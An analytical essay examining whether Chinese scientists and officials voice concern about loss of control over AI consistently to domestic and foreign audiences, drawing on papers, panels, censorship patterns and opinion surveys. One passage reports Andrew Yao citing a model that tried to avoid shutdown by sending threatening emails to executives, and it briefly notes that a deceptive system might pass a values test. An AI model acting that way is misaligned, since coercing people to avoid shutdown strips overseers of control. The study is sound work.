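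The paper did not have to satisfy a Western editor. Its funding came from a Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project on AI *anquan* and *zizhu kekong*, roughly "independent and controllable", a phrase that usually refers to technology free of foreign suppliers. Its English abstract lists the same risks and remedies as the Chinese one. The paper is a clear case of Chinese scientists warning Chinese readers about loss of control before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

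The authors may still have been repeating Western ideas without thinking hard about them, which is a weaker form of the charge. Logogram found the paper rambling. For example, it calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AGI human values, then says that recreating those values this way would be extremely difficult. But people can be sincere even when their reasoning is borrowed or muddled, and the authors were repeating these ideas to a Chinese audience.

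Liu and colleagues also wrote in the paper that Chinese academics and companies were paying more attention to developing AI than to AGI security, and that China lagged behind other countries in research on the subject. These remarks fit poorly with the paper's use as evidence of widespread Chinese concern.

According to Sheehan, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility at the July 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's most prominent annual AI gathering, while Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Concordia AI lists Gao, alongside Yoshua Bengio, among the experts at a forum it hosted there on 5 July, but Sheehan does not say at which session Gao made the remark. An international conference would have been a good place to sound alarmed if Gao had wanted to please foreigners, but his remark was less alarming than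 the Chinese paper.

This may not be a change of mind. The 2021 paper cited researchers who thought AGI was decades away, and a distant event can still be catastrophic. It is also unclear which of the seven authors wrote the paper's warning of catastrophe. The comparison does not support the charge, but it is too loose to show that Gao says the same thing to everyone.

### Andrew Yao in the Chinese press

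Yao spoke about similar dangers to Chinese and foreign audiences within a few weeks, and his remarks in Chinese were at least as vivid as the statement he signed with foreigners. In June 2025 the Chinese news site Science Net reported his comments on the "existential risks" (生存性风险) of large language models. According to *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025), he gave the example of a model that tried to avoid being shut down by sending threatening internal emails to company executives. The following month he signed the Shanghai IDAIS statement on deceptive AI.

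Later that July he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AGI was arriving faster than expected, and that he was concerned because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). One would expect a theoretical computer scientist to worry about this, and it doesn't read like a phrase he learned for foreign audiences.

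Yao's talks at the 2024 conference show how much a reporter can change the emphasis. Tsinghua University reported that his keynote at a forum there covered existential threats along with risks to information, the physical world and biology. TMTPost's *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* led with data security and added his estimate that AI might raise world output from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion. A reader comparing a foreign account of the keynote with TMTPost's article might conclude that Yao had toned down his warning for Chinese business readers, when a journalist had just chosen a different part of what he said. A sound comparison needs full transcripts, and few exist in both languages.

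Yao's consistency is good evidence that he doesn't save his warnings for foreigners. But he is only one person, and since he helped found IDAIS, he is probably among the most committed.

### Two hours in Beijing

There is a fuller record of a panel held in Beijing in March 2024, the same month as the second IDAIS meeting. The Intellectual, a Chinese non-profit that runs a popular science account on the messaging app WeChat, hosted it. The panellists were Xue Lan, Zhang HongJiang and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Zhou Zhonghe, an evolutionary biologist who edits The Intellectual, moderated. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) reports that all of them had attended the IDAIS meeting. It includes a machine-assisted English translation that was checked only for obvious errors.

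The discussion was in Chinese, before a live audience. One questioner worked at the AI company Zhipu and another at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. So the audience was domestic, though highly educated. The first questioner had graduated from Schwarzman College, where most students come from abroad.

Human extinction came up once. Zhou asked how to handle the safety risks of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and alter. Zhang replied that all models should pass a safety certification before release. He added that he had heard at a closed-door meeting that 95 percent of research spending on nuclear power equipment goes on safety. Shouldn't 10 or 15 percent of AI research spending go on safety, he asked, "because this technology may also lead to human extinction?" He had no foreign colleague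 to impress and nobody had asked him about extinction, so the remark is better evidence of his views than a signature on a joint statement. The 2023 paper signed by Yao and Xue called for much more, asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Xue had signed the red lines against runaway AI at IDAIS that month, but on the panel he emphasized people who misuse AI. He compared AI with biotechnology and said that anyone who intends harm will find a way whether or not a model is open. He wanted open source encouraged, at least at the research stage. He also called for a global mechanism to prevent and control risks, which fits what he says abroad.

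The panellists spent most of the two hours on other topics, including OpenAI's new video generator Sora and which jobs AI would replace. They agreed that China's main shortage was talent rather than chips. Li said that Sora's release had made him feel ByteDance needed to move quickly, and that Chinese companies and universities had to narrow the gap with OpenAI. Zhang, the one panellist who mentioned extinction, argued more strongly than anyone for making models larger. The two questioners asked about selling products overseas, OpenAI's plan to raise $7 trillion for chips, how to rank China's shortages, and whether the state could pool its computing power, but neither asked about safety.

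The moderator chose the panel's subjects, just as the organisers of IDAIS choose theirs, and he never asked whether people might lose control of AI. The panel is therefore weak evidence that the speakers had stopped worrying about AI risk after the IDAIS meeting, but better evidence of how much priority they give it. A foreigner who meets these men only at IDAIS hears them discuss catastrophe for days at a time, and could easily assume that it takes up a similar share of their thinking.

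Xue's emphasis can also stay the same when he speaks to foreigners. During the 2024 World AI Conference, Xinmin Evening News' *以善治促善智* (2024) summarized his views for Shanghai readers under a headline about closing the digital divide. He cited an analysis that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets in the United Nations' development goals, praised China's system of rules, and called for international exchange on AI safety. He struck much the same balance on Senator Sanders's panel nearly two years later.

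Chinese institutions also tell foreigners things they would rather not hear. An English essay on the website of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua University argues that the logic of AI safety has been "inverted", because people construct stories about risk first and then deduce the technical threats from them. It describes the power to define risk as a way of making one's own definition the unquestioned "scientific consensus". The centre is unlikely to have published this if it wanted only to flatter Western safety researchers.

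### Western warnings in Chinese translation

Chinese readers do not depend on their own scientists for warnings about AI. Bit Wise notes that several Chinese outlets quickly translate and discuss interviews with Bengio, Stuart Russell or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Calvin Duff studied this coverage during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, and published the results in AI Frontiers as *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026).

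Duff collected mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays predicting superintelligent AI within a few years. The essays were *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *The Adolescence of Technology* by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Duff's 61 main sources included WeChat accounts, financial news sites and threads on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. He found more than twenty articles each on *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology* but only six on *Superintelligence Strategy*. Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. His article does not give his search terms or explain how he classified the sources, so another researcher could not repeat the count exactly.

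Duff classified 85 percent of the sources, about 52 of the 61, as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the content of *AI 2027*. He describes the overall response as "serious, sympathetic engagement", and the tone of some examples supports this. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front had already gone over a cliff. But a neutral summary doesn't show that its writer believes the essay, and a technology site may cover it because readers enjoy dramatic predictions. View counts are even weaker evidence of belief, since people also open articles they think are silly.

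The sample could not include outlets that ignored the essays, a limitation it shares with a keyword search for "extinction". Duff's study therefore shows that Western warnings are easy to find in Chinese, but not what share of Chinese technology coverage they make up. Duff advises organisers of unofficial dialogues that they can assume technically literate guests know the Western arguments. This seems reasonable, as long as organisers don't also assume that those guests accept the arguments.

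The Chinese versions also often leave out competition between the United States and China, which is central to all four essays. Only 43 percent of Duff's sources mentioned it. The figure was 60 percent for coverage of *AI 2027* and 18 percent for coverage of Amodei's essay, in which he treats the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, translated almost all of Amodei's text but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party. A headhunting firm replaced the Party's name with "large state entities".

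Duff thought editors had probably made these cuts themselves, since the original essays are freely accessible in China and some sources did discuss China openly. Readers may also care more about new technology than about geopolitics. Either way, many Chinese readers get a Western warning about AI without the part that describes their own government as one of the dangers. Their polite reception of Amodei's essay is therefore weak evidence of how they would receive the full text.

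### What censors remove and what they allow

A scientist who says different things in English and Chinese is not necessarily more sincere in Chinese, although the forum contributor's charge assumes so, because the home audience includes employers, funders and censors. Logogram expects shrewd Chinese experts to avoid stating beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and thinks some prominent people may repeat messages they have been told to promote. Experts have more freedom where the leadership has not settled its view.

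Censorship removes some kinds of pessimism about AI. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) reports that the state has censored articles asking whether China is becoming an "AI island" cut off from foreign tools, and articles warning that AI will lower the quality of creative work. After Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, warned that mass surveillance and a planned national online identity system would extend state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) adds that censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and that state media have compared taxi drivers who fear for their jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. The newspaper says only that officials "may" be silencing pessimists, and gives other reasons for Chinese optimism, including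 how useful people find AI in daily life.

Yet Chinese outlets publish plenty of criticism. Fu collected complaints from economists, engineers and officials about wasteful local investment, exaggerated claims for language models and job losses. In one, a dean at Beijing Normal University argued in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, for putting employment first. Wang suggests that worries about jobs and scams can appear, especially when the writer frames them as a matter of responsible governance, which would explain why these complaints were published despite the deletions. Objecting to the state's cameras challenges it in a way that advising it to improve unemployment insurance does not.

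Warnings about loss of control are permitted. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to always remain under human control, and Xi repeated the idea in his global initiative two years later. In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control was a red line, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The New York Times reports that Xi has since warned a meeting of Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control". A scientist who fears runaway AI can therefore say so in words close to the leaders' own and propose more state supervision as the remedy. A scientist who doesn't fear it but wants a grant or a committee seat can say the same things.

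State newspapers print such warnings too. In February 2026 China Daily, which publishes in English largely for foreigners, ran an article saying that small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could have "catastrophic consequences". Its publication shows that the state allows the subject, but not how many Chinese scientists would have written the same thing unprompted.

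These rules can mislead a Western reader in either direction. Suppose a Chinese researcher thinks AI surveillance is the greatest danger, followed by reckless competition between companies, with loss of control a distant third. She can write freely about loss of control and carefully about competition, but she might lose her account if she writes about surveillance. Anyone who read only her published work would overestimate how much she fears loss of control and underestimate how much she fears AI overall.

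## Scholars and policy advisers who address Chinese readers

In November 2025 Daniel Fu surveyed Chinese scepticism about AI for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, and named eighteen critics. Only two, Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, spoke of existential risk or machines that surpass human intelligence, and foreign organisers already invite both men regularly. Most of the others complained about wasted investment, exaggerated claims, lost jobs or weak growth. Xue Lan and Gao Wen have each signed warnings about loss of control, but Fu quoted them on other matters. Xue said that people who try to move from a company back to a university often can't get permission, and Gao said that Chinese data makes up only 1.3 percent of the world's large-model datasets.

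Fu doesn't explain how he found these people. He set out to describe sceptics, so he had no reason to count the experts who are content with the state's plans. He relied mainly on Chinese state media and commercial news sites, but also used Singaporean and German outlets. One of the critics he cites, the economist Xu Chenggang, works at Stanford. The remarks date from July 2021 to September 2025. Fu wrote that the body of sceptics is growing, but a single collection can't show growth. He also called doubt about language models the prevailing consensus, based on a survey from March 2023, before China had released a chatbot of its own.

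His survey is still useful because it includes economists and officials whom the organisers of an AI safety meeting would have little reason to invite. It has less on scientists who fear a catastrophe and almost nothing on people who want China to move faster.

### Scientists who fear catastrophe but are less known abroad

Logogram wrote about Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo because they talk about safety more than most Chinese scientists but get less Western coverage than some others who do. They are good evidence that scientists less familiar to Western readers also worry about safety, but since Logogram chose them partly for talking about it, they don't show how common that worry is.

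Huang is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015, six years before he and Gao Wen wrote their paper on the dangers of AGI, he argued that nothing fundamental prevented machines from surpassing the human brain. He hoped that such a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that it might be a devil. In 2023 he signed an American open letter asking laboratories to pause development of models larger than GPT-4 for six months.

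By mid-2025 Huang was telling an interviewer that people should speed up defences rather than slow down AI. He said it was better to build a stronger shield than to blunt a spear because it might be too sharp. Logogram found little sign that his academy follows this advice, since it has not produced much safety research. Huang has consistently expected AGI around 2045, which gives him less reason to hurry than someone who expects it in a few years.

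Zhou, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has put more resources behind his warnings. He worked for IBM in the United States for over a decade and later led AI at the online retailer JD.com. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, he called for more safety research. He has also proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He presented the idea soon after METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a similar graph, and Logogram suspects he had seen it. His laboratory does much of China's best work on testing for such abilities.

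Zhou and his co-authors also sorted safety methods into three layers. The lowest is basic training that makes a model behave roughly as people want, the middle is methods that let people inspect or correct it, and the top is the system's reflection on its own values. Logogram thought that some of the sorting made little sense and that several entries were research goals rather than usable methods. SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's main attempt to build safety into a model from the start, went through much the same training as other advanced models.

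Zhang Bo helped found the field of AI in China and is dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In a 2022 speech at a Chinese internet conference, he said that scientists had once expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence. "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary," he said. Zhang was talking about how hard it is to control today's neural networks, though a Western reader could easily take the remark as a warning about runaway AI. The present danger he stressed was fraud with deepfakes, and he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons.

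Zhang has also warned about superintelligence, saying that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He sees a conflict between intelligence and obedience, because a machine needs some freedom to become intelligent. As Logogram points out, he has a commercial reason to stress the problem, since he is chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI security products. That doesn't make him wrong, and Western scientists who run safety companies have the same incentive.

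### Doubts about large language models

Zhu Songchun thinks that large language models will never lead to general intelligence. He once compared Chinese progress on them to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zhu is dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, directs a state-backed institute that aims to build general AI, and sits on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body.

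In *Song-Chun Zhu*, Yuan (2025) reported a January 2025 interview in which Zhu called China's "Battle of the Hundred Models", the 2023 rush to launch imitations of ChatGPT, a waste of society's resources. He blamed an American "narrative" that only vast amounts of data, computing power and chips can produce general AI. He argued that this narrative discourages other countries while capital flows to American companies. He wanted China to rely on its own ideas and build systems that learn many tasks from little data.

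The interview appeared in Chinese but wasn't necessarily meant only for a domestic audience, because the outlet belongs to China News Service, a state agency that writes for Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan, the Chinese diaspora and foreigners with ties to China. Zhu's call for confidence may partly have been meant for those readers, although he had made a similar argument in a speech at Peking University the day before.

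Zhu does not deny that AI needs controlling. He wants a general AI to act on values of its own, and he has designed the Tong Test, which scores a system's values as well as its abilities. He thinks people fear AI because they don't trust large models, and that they would trust a machine that shared their values. A Western safety researcher would ask how anyone could check that the machine really held those values. Zhu's answer is the test, but a deceptive system might pass it.

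Yuan's term for general AI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), adds to the confusion. His translator notes that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI by it, while the English term AGI suggests one that thinks like a human. A foreigner who reads that China is pursuing "AGI" may therefore imagine something more dramatic than the Chinese speaker meant.

Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and former president of the China Computer Federation, complained in or before December 2024 that people generalise from isolated successes with AI without regard to context and end up promising too much. In April 2025 Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates large models, said that they were still far from being real tools of production. He seems to think that they do less than their makers claim.

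Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected similar doubts in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They quoted ten senior scientists, whose views differ more than the title suggests. Zhu thinks that making language models larger will bring no progress. Tang Jie of Tsinghua, who has designed several such models, expects them to keep improving with size but thinks that human-level AI will also need experience of the physical world. Huang Tiejun largely agrees with Tang.

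Hannas and colleagues then looked for the same doubts in research papers. Keyword searches for general AI and language models produced 78 papers, mostly by Chinese authors and from 2021 or later. They discarded 15 as off topic, and a specialist chose 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of work on problems that keep language models from becoming general. Zhu is an author of six of the 24, so a quarter of the sample comes from the best-known critic and his colleagues. Some of the other papers hardly count as criticism. One surveys the false statements that language models produce, and another describes a more efficient way to adapt a model to new tasks, both the kind of work researchers do when they want language models to succeed.

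The official plans that the report describes also focus mostly on language models. Beijing's city government issued a plan in May 2023 with five items on general AI. Four concerned language models, and only one called for "new paths" such as robots that learn from their surroundings and systems modelled on the brain. The scientists made most of their remarks in 2023 and 2024, and models have since improved so much that some complaints, such as those about weak logical reasoning, may be out of date.

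Scientists who doubt language models can still fear catastrophe. At least three of the ten, Huang, Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin, have signed or written warnings about advanced AI. But someone who believes that today's models are a dead end has less reason to want emergency limits on them. Hannas and colleagues concluded instead that China might reach general AI first by a route that Americans neglect, and they recommended that the United States fund alternatives and watch Chinese research more closely.

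### Waste, debt and lost jobs

At the 2025 annual meetings of China's legislature and political advisory body, Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that every province and city did not need to duplicate the others' AI projects, and warned that doing so could leave overcapacity and "a tangle of bad debts". Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry, made a similar complaint about local tax breaks and investment. Fu gives the example of Guangxi, a region of little importance to Chinese AI, whose Party secretary said it "cannot be absent" from the industry.

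This worry has clearly reached China's top leadership. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked a national conference on urban policy whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. His question was about which provinces should build AI, and he could have asked the same about steel, but Fu took it as a sign that Party leaders increasingly recognise the dangers of unchecked AI development.

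Labour economists worry instead about jobs and workers' incomes. Cai Fang, who directs a population and labour institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said in May 2025 that technological progress does not trickle down to employment, and pointed to the jobs that industrial robots have already displaced. Nie Huihua, deputy dean of a policy institute at Renmin University in Beijing, said in October 2024 that the gains from adopting AI go to business owners rather than workers. Huang Yiping, who leads Peking University's National School of Development, cited Samsung factories that run with very few people and asked how workers would earn a stable income.

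These economists all believe that AI works well enough to replace people, but others think it may do too little. Wu Xiaoying, also at Peking University, compared AI to the Solow paradox, the economist Robert Solow's observation that computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Few of these economists would have much to say at a meeting about deceptive AI systems, but a Chinese minister may find their questions more pressing than deception.

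### Those who want faster development

Foreign analysts rarely collect the views of Chinese experts who favour rapid development, perhaps because that is official policy and already well known. Fu mentions a group of advisers who call AI a "new productive force" and an engine of growth, but the only one he names is Ji Mo, who holds no government post. She is chief China economist at the Singaporean bank DBS, and said in May 2025 that AI could partly offset the effects of an ageing population.

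Wu Zhaohui is a better example of someone close to power. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a set of translations with commentary from an American think tank, includes remarks he made as deputy science minister. An analyst who introduced them concluded that the government sees AI as a key means of transforming the economy and thinks it has the most promise in manufacturing. By March 2024 Wu had become vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he urged China to pursue general AI by several routes at once, evidently in response to the doubts about language models.

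Many of the critics also want AI development. Zhu wants China to lead the world in general AI, and Huang thinks AI could help humanity deal with climate change and expand into space. Critics who complain about duplicated projects are usually advising on how to develop AI more efficiently.

### What Tan Tieniu told the legislature

Scientists also advise officials directly. On 26 October 2018, Tan, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes laws when the full legislature is not sitting. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published the lecture in English a month later. The lecture's date comes from *CHINA-INTERNAL*, a bulletin from the Indian research centre CCAS.

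In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) made 22 numbered points about the state of AI, its future and what China should do. By a rough count, seven are about rivalry between companies or countries, or China's need to catch up. Four are about law, ethics and social effects, and none is mainly about keeping control of very capable machines.

He gave the legislators many measures of China's gap with America, including that America had 1,325 high-quality papers on leading topics and China had 248. He reminded them of the American ban on supplying the telecoms company ZTE, and concluded that China needed its own "independent and controllable" chips and software.

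Tan did describe a "devil camp" that considers AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he cited a report by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others on the malicious use of AI. He called Chinese regulation backward and asked for a strong system of supervision. But he said one popular misconception was that robots would rule the world within thirty years and enslave humans. He said such ideas could harm the development of AI and that scientists should try to relieve the public's "panic".

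He also complained that local governments and investors had rushed into AI like a swarm and would scatter just as quickly. He used almost the same phrase in 2025, so he was still worried about waste more than six years later, after the release of ChatGPT. It is less clear whether he still considers fear of machine rule a misconception.

Officials heard more than that one lecture. Within days, Gao Wen addressed a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on the same subject. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the official report explains that leaders use these sessions to hear from experts and to send signals to lower officials. Three years later, Gao co-wrote the paper on the dangers of AGI. So the Politburo has heard from at least one scientist who later warned of catastrophe, though he may not have raised that danger in 2018.

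### How the balance has changed

Sheehan argued in an article for the Carnegie Endowment that by August 2024 concern about AI safety had spread from elite scientists to some policymakers (2024). At the next Politburo session on AI, in 2025, Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which gives some idea of how far the concern had spread.

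In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, specialists disagreed about what this meant. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that the official report had a whole paragraph on safety, while such documents often have only a sentence or two, but that Xi did not say which risks he meant. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. The report mentioned neither language models nor AGI, and the invited expert, Zheng Nanning, specialised in computer vision and pattern recognition, as Tan does. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought Xi was mainly responding to American controls on chips.

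Scott Singer gave the clearest estimate of the worried scientists' standing when he wrote that the Chinese AI safety movement was gaining influence but was "still a minority position in Chinese tech policy circles". Singer saw Xi's words as a sign of progress for the movement, so he had no obvious reason to understate its size.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders judged the country's technology and economy. An adviser who recommends caution may therefore get a better hearing in some years than in others, even if neither the adviser nor the leaders change their minds about the danger. In July 2026 Xi himself gave the keynote at the World AI Conference and called for preventing loss of control. DigiChina's *Forum* describes the conference as a chance for Beijing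 to offer the world a different model of AI development from America's. Scientists who fear runaway AI and those who want to build and export more AI can now both quote Xi.

### Denial, a different risk or little interest

These sources contain little outright denial that AI is dangerous, although a reader who knew only the joint statements might suppose that Chinese experts who don't sign them deny it. Tan came closest in 2018, when he rejected the idea that robots would take over within thirty years, but he didn't reject the possibility that AI could do serious harm. Zhu denies that language models will lead to general AI, but he wants to build general AI by other means and takes the question of its values seriously.

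Most of the people Fu quotes worry about something other than catastrophe. Lack of interest in it probably explains part of this, but these sources can't show how much. An economist who writes about jobs and never mentions runaway AI may find the idea absurd, or may think it a matter for engineers. Some advice also never reaches the public. Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School notes in *Shooting the Suns*, an essay on Chinese AI in The Ideas Letter, that the Party has long let intellectuals shape policy through internal channels.

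Bequelin also suggests a political reason for the difference. He argues that in Chinese political thinking, AI is an instrument whose effects the Party is responsible for, rather than a force that nobody can control. Officials who think this way would naturally ask their advisers about unemployment and bad debts, which people already blame on the government. But the attitude isn't universal, since Huang Tiejun and Zhang Bo have both said publicly that people could lose control of advanced machines.

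These differences can make Chinese policy hard for foreigners to interpret. If Beijing told half its provinces to stop building AI data centres next year, some Western readers would conclude that the scientists from the dialogues had persuaded it to slow down. The debt Tan complains about would explain the decision just as well, and the provinces still allowed to build might go faster.

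## Surveys of Chinese researchers, students and the public

A survey can collect views on runaway AI from people whom no dialogue organiser would invite and who may never have written about the subject. But researchers still have to find respondents, and most surveys of Chinese opinion on AI risk have recruited them through WeChat, campus forums or commercial online panels.

Two of the surveys come from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing organisation founded by Zeng Yi. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports answers from 2021 about "strong AI", defined as AI that equals or surpasses people in every respect. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports what Chinese respondents said in April 2023 about the American open letter on pausing the largest models.

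*Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports the answers of students at China's two most prestigious universities. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a poll of the public in 47 countries. Journalists usually call it the KPMG survey, after the accounting firm that helped pay for it. AI Impacts, an American research group, surveys people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives some of their answers by region. In ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, examined an older international poll.

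The table lists what each survey asked about AI's benefits or dangers.

| Survey and date of answers | Who answered | Question | Result | Whom the result can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll, 2019, in ChinAI | Over 3,700 people in China, interviewed face to face | Will machines that think and make decisions mostly cause harm in the next twenty years? | 9% yes; about 20% "don't know" | People in most of China, before ChatGPT |
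| Zeng and Sun, May–July 2021 | 1,032 people, mostly through an open link shared on WeChat | "Do you think Strong AI poses existential risks to human?" | 68% yes | People in and near the researchers' own networks |
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, to 4 April 2023 | 566 people, recruited by unstated means | Do you support a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4? | 27% yes; 6% wanted to pause all large-model research; 31% no; 30% thought a pause would not work | Unclear; mostly people who already knew about large models |
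| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, October 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers worldwide | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | Median 10% for those educated in Asia, 5% for North America and for Europe | Internationally published researchers who studied in Asia, wherever they work now |
| Corvino and Li, 18–20 April 2024 | 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, through campus forums | "AI will do more good than harm for society" | 80% agreed, 7% disagreed | Forum users at two elite universities |
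| Same students | | "AI should be regulated by the Chinese government" | 85% agreed, 6% disagreed | |
| Same students | | How worried are you that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race"? | 17% worried, 64% not | |
| Same students | | "What are the most likely causes of human extinction?" | Misaligned AI came last | |
| Gillespie and colleagues, November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | Members of online panels in mainland China, among 48,340 people worldwide | "For you personally", how do AI's benefits compare to its risks? | 69% said benefits outweigh risks, 10% the reverse | Urban, highly educated internet users |

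### The surveys from Zeng Yi's centre

Zeng and Sun released their questionnaire publicly and shared it in groups of friends and on WeChat Moments, where users post to their contacts. The people most likely to see it were therefore contacts of AI ethics researchers, followed by contacts of those contacts. Anyone who chose to answer 13 questions about strong AI in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, was probably already interested in the subject.

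The respondents were also less specialised than later accounts suggest. Corvino and Li described them as students and scholars in AI-related fields, but Zeng and Sun reported that only 29 percent were AI scholars or developers. The largest group, at 38 percent, came from professions outside science and scholarship. The AI specialists were less convinced of the existential risk than the others, so even within this sample, the overall figure of 68 percent overstates the share of specialists who saw such a risk.

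Sixty-three of the respondents held honours from Chinese scientific bodies, which had invited them to take part. These senior experts provide a partial check on the responses gathered through the open link, and 72 percent of them saw an existential risk. But Zeng and Sun do not say how many other invitees did not respond, and in a group this small, one person's answer shifts the result by more than one and a half percentage points. One of the inviting bodies was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose head, Huang Tiejun, helped with the outreach in the same year that he and Gao Wen published their own warning about AGI.

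Zeng and Sun didn't ask how large the existential risk was, and respondents could say there was one while believing that strong AI was a century away. About 77 percent thought people should develop strong AI, and about 69 percent thought it could live in harmony with humans. If everyone answered the questions about risk and development, at least 45 percent must have thought that strong AI posed an existential risk and that people should develop it anyway.

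Zeng and Sun's findings on timing have also caused confusion. Corvino and Li wrote that around 90 percent of these respondents expected strong AI only after 2120, but that figure includes everyone who chose any date, and the most popular choice was 2050. The mistake is easy to make because Zeng and Sun's English summary is badly worded, but it makes a group with mixed expectations appear to see no urgency.

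The centre says only that the 566 respondents to its survey on the pause letter lived in most of China's provinces. Some 92 percent had already heard of giant AI models and 85 percent had used them, which would have been unusual for a cross-section of China in the spring of 2023. The report's arithmetic is also careless, since it attributes one opinion to 0.15 percent of participants, which is less than one person.

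Still, the results don't suggest that Zeng's centre picked people who would support the letter. Respondents split roughly into thirds between those who supported some kind of pause, those who opposed one and those who thought it would have no effect. Some of those who did not back a pause thought the call for one was "just a show". Among respondents who worked on large models, 46 percent opposed a pause, though the published percentages are consistent with a group of only 70 people.

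Ninety-one percent of the same respondents supported making a framework for ethics, safety and governance compulsory for every large model used in public-facing services. It is hard to know what they were endorsing, because the centre didn't describe the framework. The Chinese question also probably used *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, so some respondents may have had security or content control in mind rather than accidents.

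Other members of the dialogue circle have also studied opinion. *Risks and Governance of AI from the Perspective of Chinese Youth* (2020), from Fu Ying's centre, Tsinghua CISS, used questionnaires. Experts who worry about AI have a reason to pay for research on whether others do. This doesn't discredit their findings, but it makes an independent survey that states how it recruited respondents more valuable than another of the same kind.

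### Researchers educated in Asia

AI Impacts recruits from lists of published researchers, so its results depend less on respondents passing a survey link to people they know. In its 2023 survey, researchers whose first degrees were from Asia put the median chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent, compared with 5 percent among those educated in North America or Europe. This may suggest that Chinese scientists are more worried than Western ones, but the first group includes people educated anywhere in Asia.

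The figure can't support that conclusion, because it covers all of Asia and counts a person who studied in Beijing and now works in California as Asian. The same survey also contains evidence against the conclusion. When researchers divided their expectations between good and bad outcomes from human-level AI, those educated in Asia gave "extremely bad" a median of 5 percent, the same as the North Americans, and gave the good outcomes more weight.

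Even the regional labels are uncertain. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, warns that inferring respondents' region of origin from their undergraduate university can misclassify up to 20 percent of them.

In an earlier AI Impacts survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers with first degrees from China expected human-level AI in a median of 28 years, against 76 for those with first degrees from the United States. Zeng and Sun, however, concluded from their own survey that Chinese scholars expect it somewhat later than foreigners do. The two studies used different definitions and questioned different people, and many of the Chinese-educated researchers in the 2017 survey had left Asia. A writer can therefore cite a survey to support either the claim that Chinese experts think AGI is near or the claim that they think it is distant.

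### Students who want regulation but do not fear extinction

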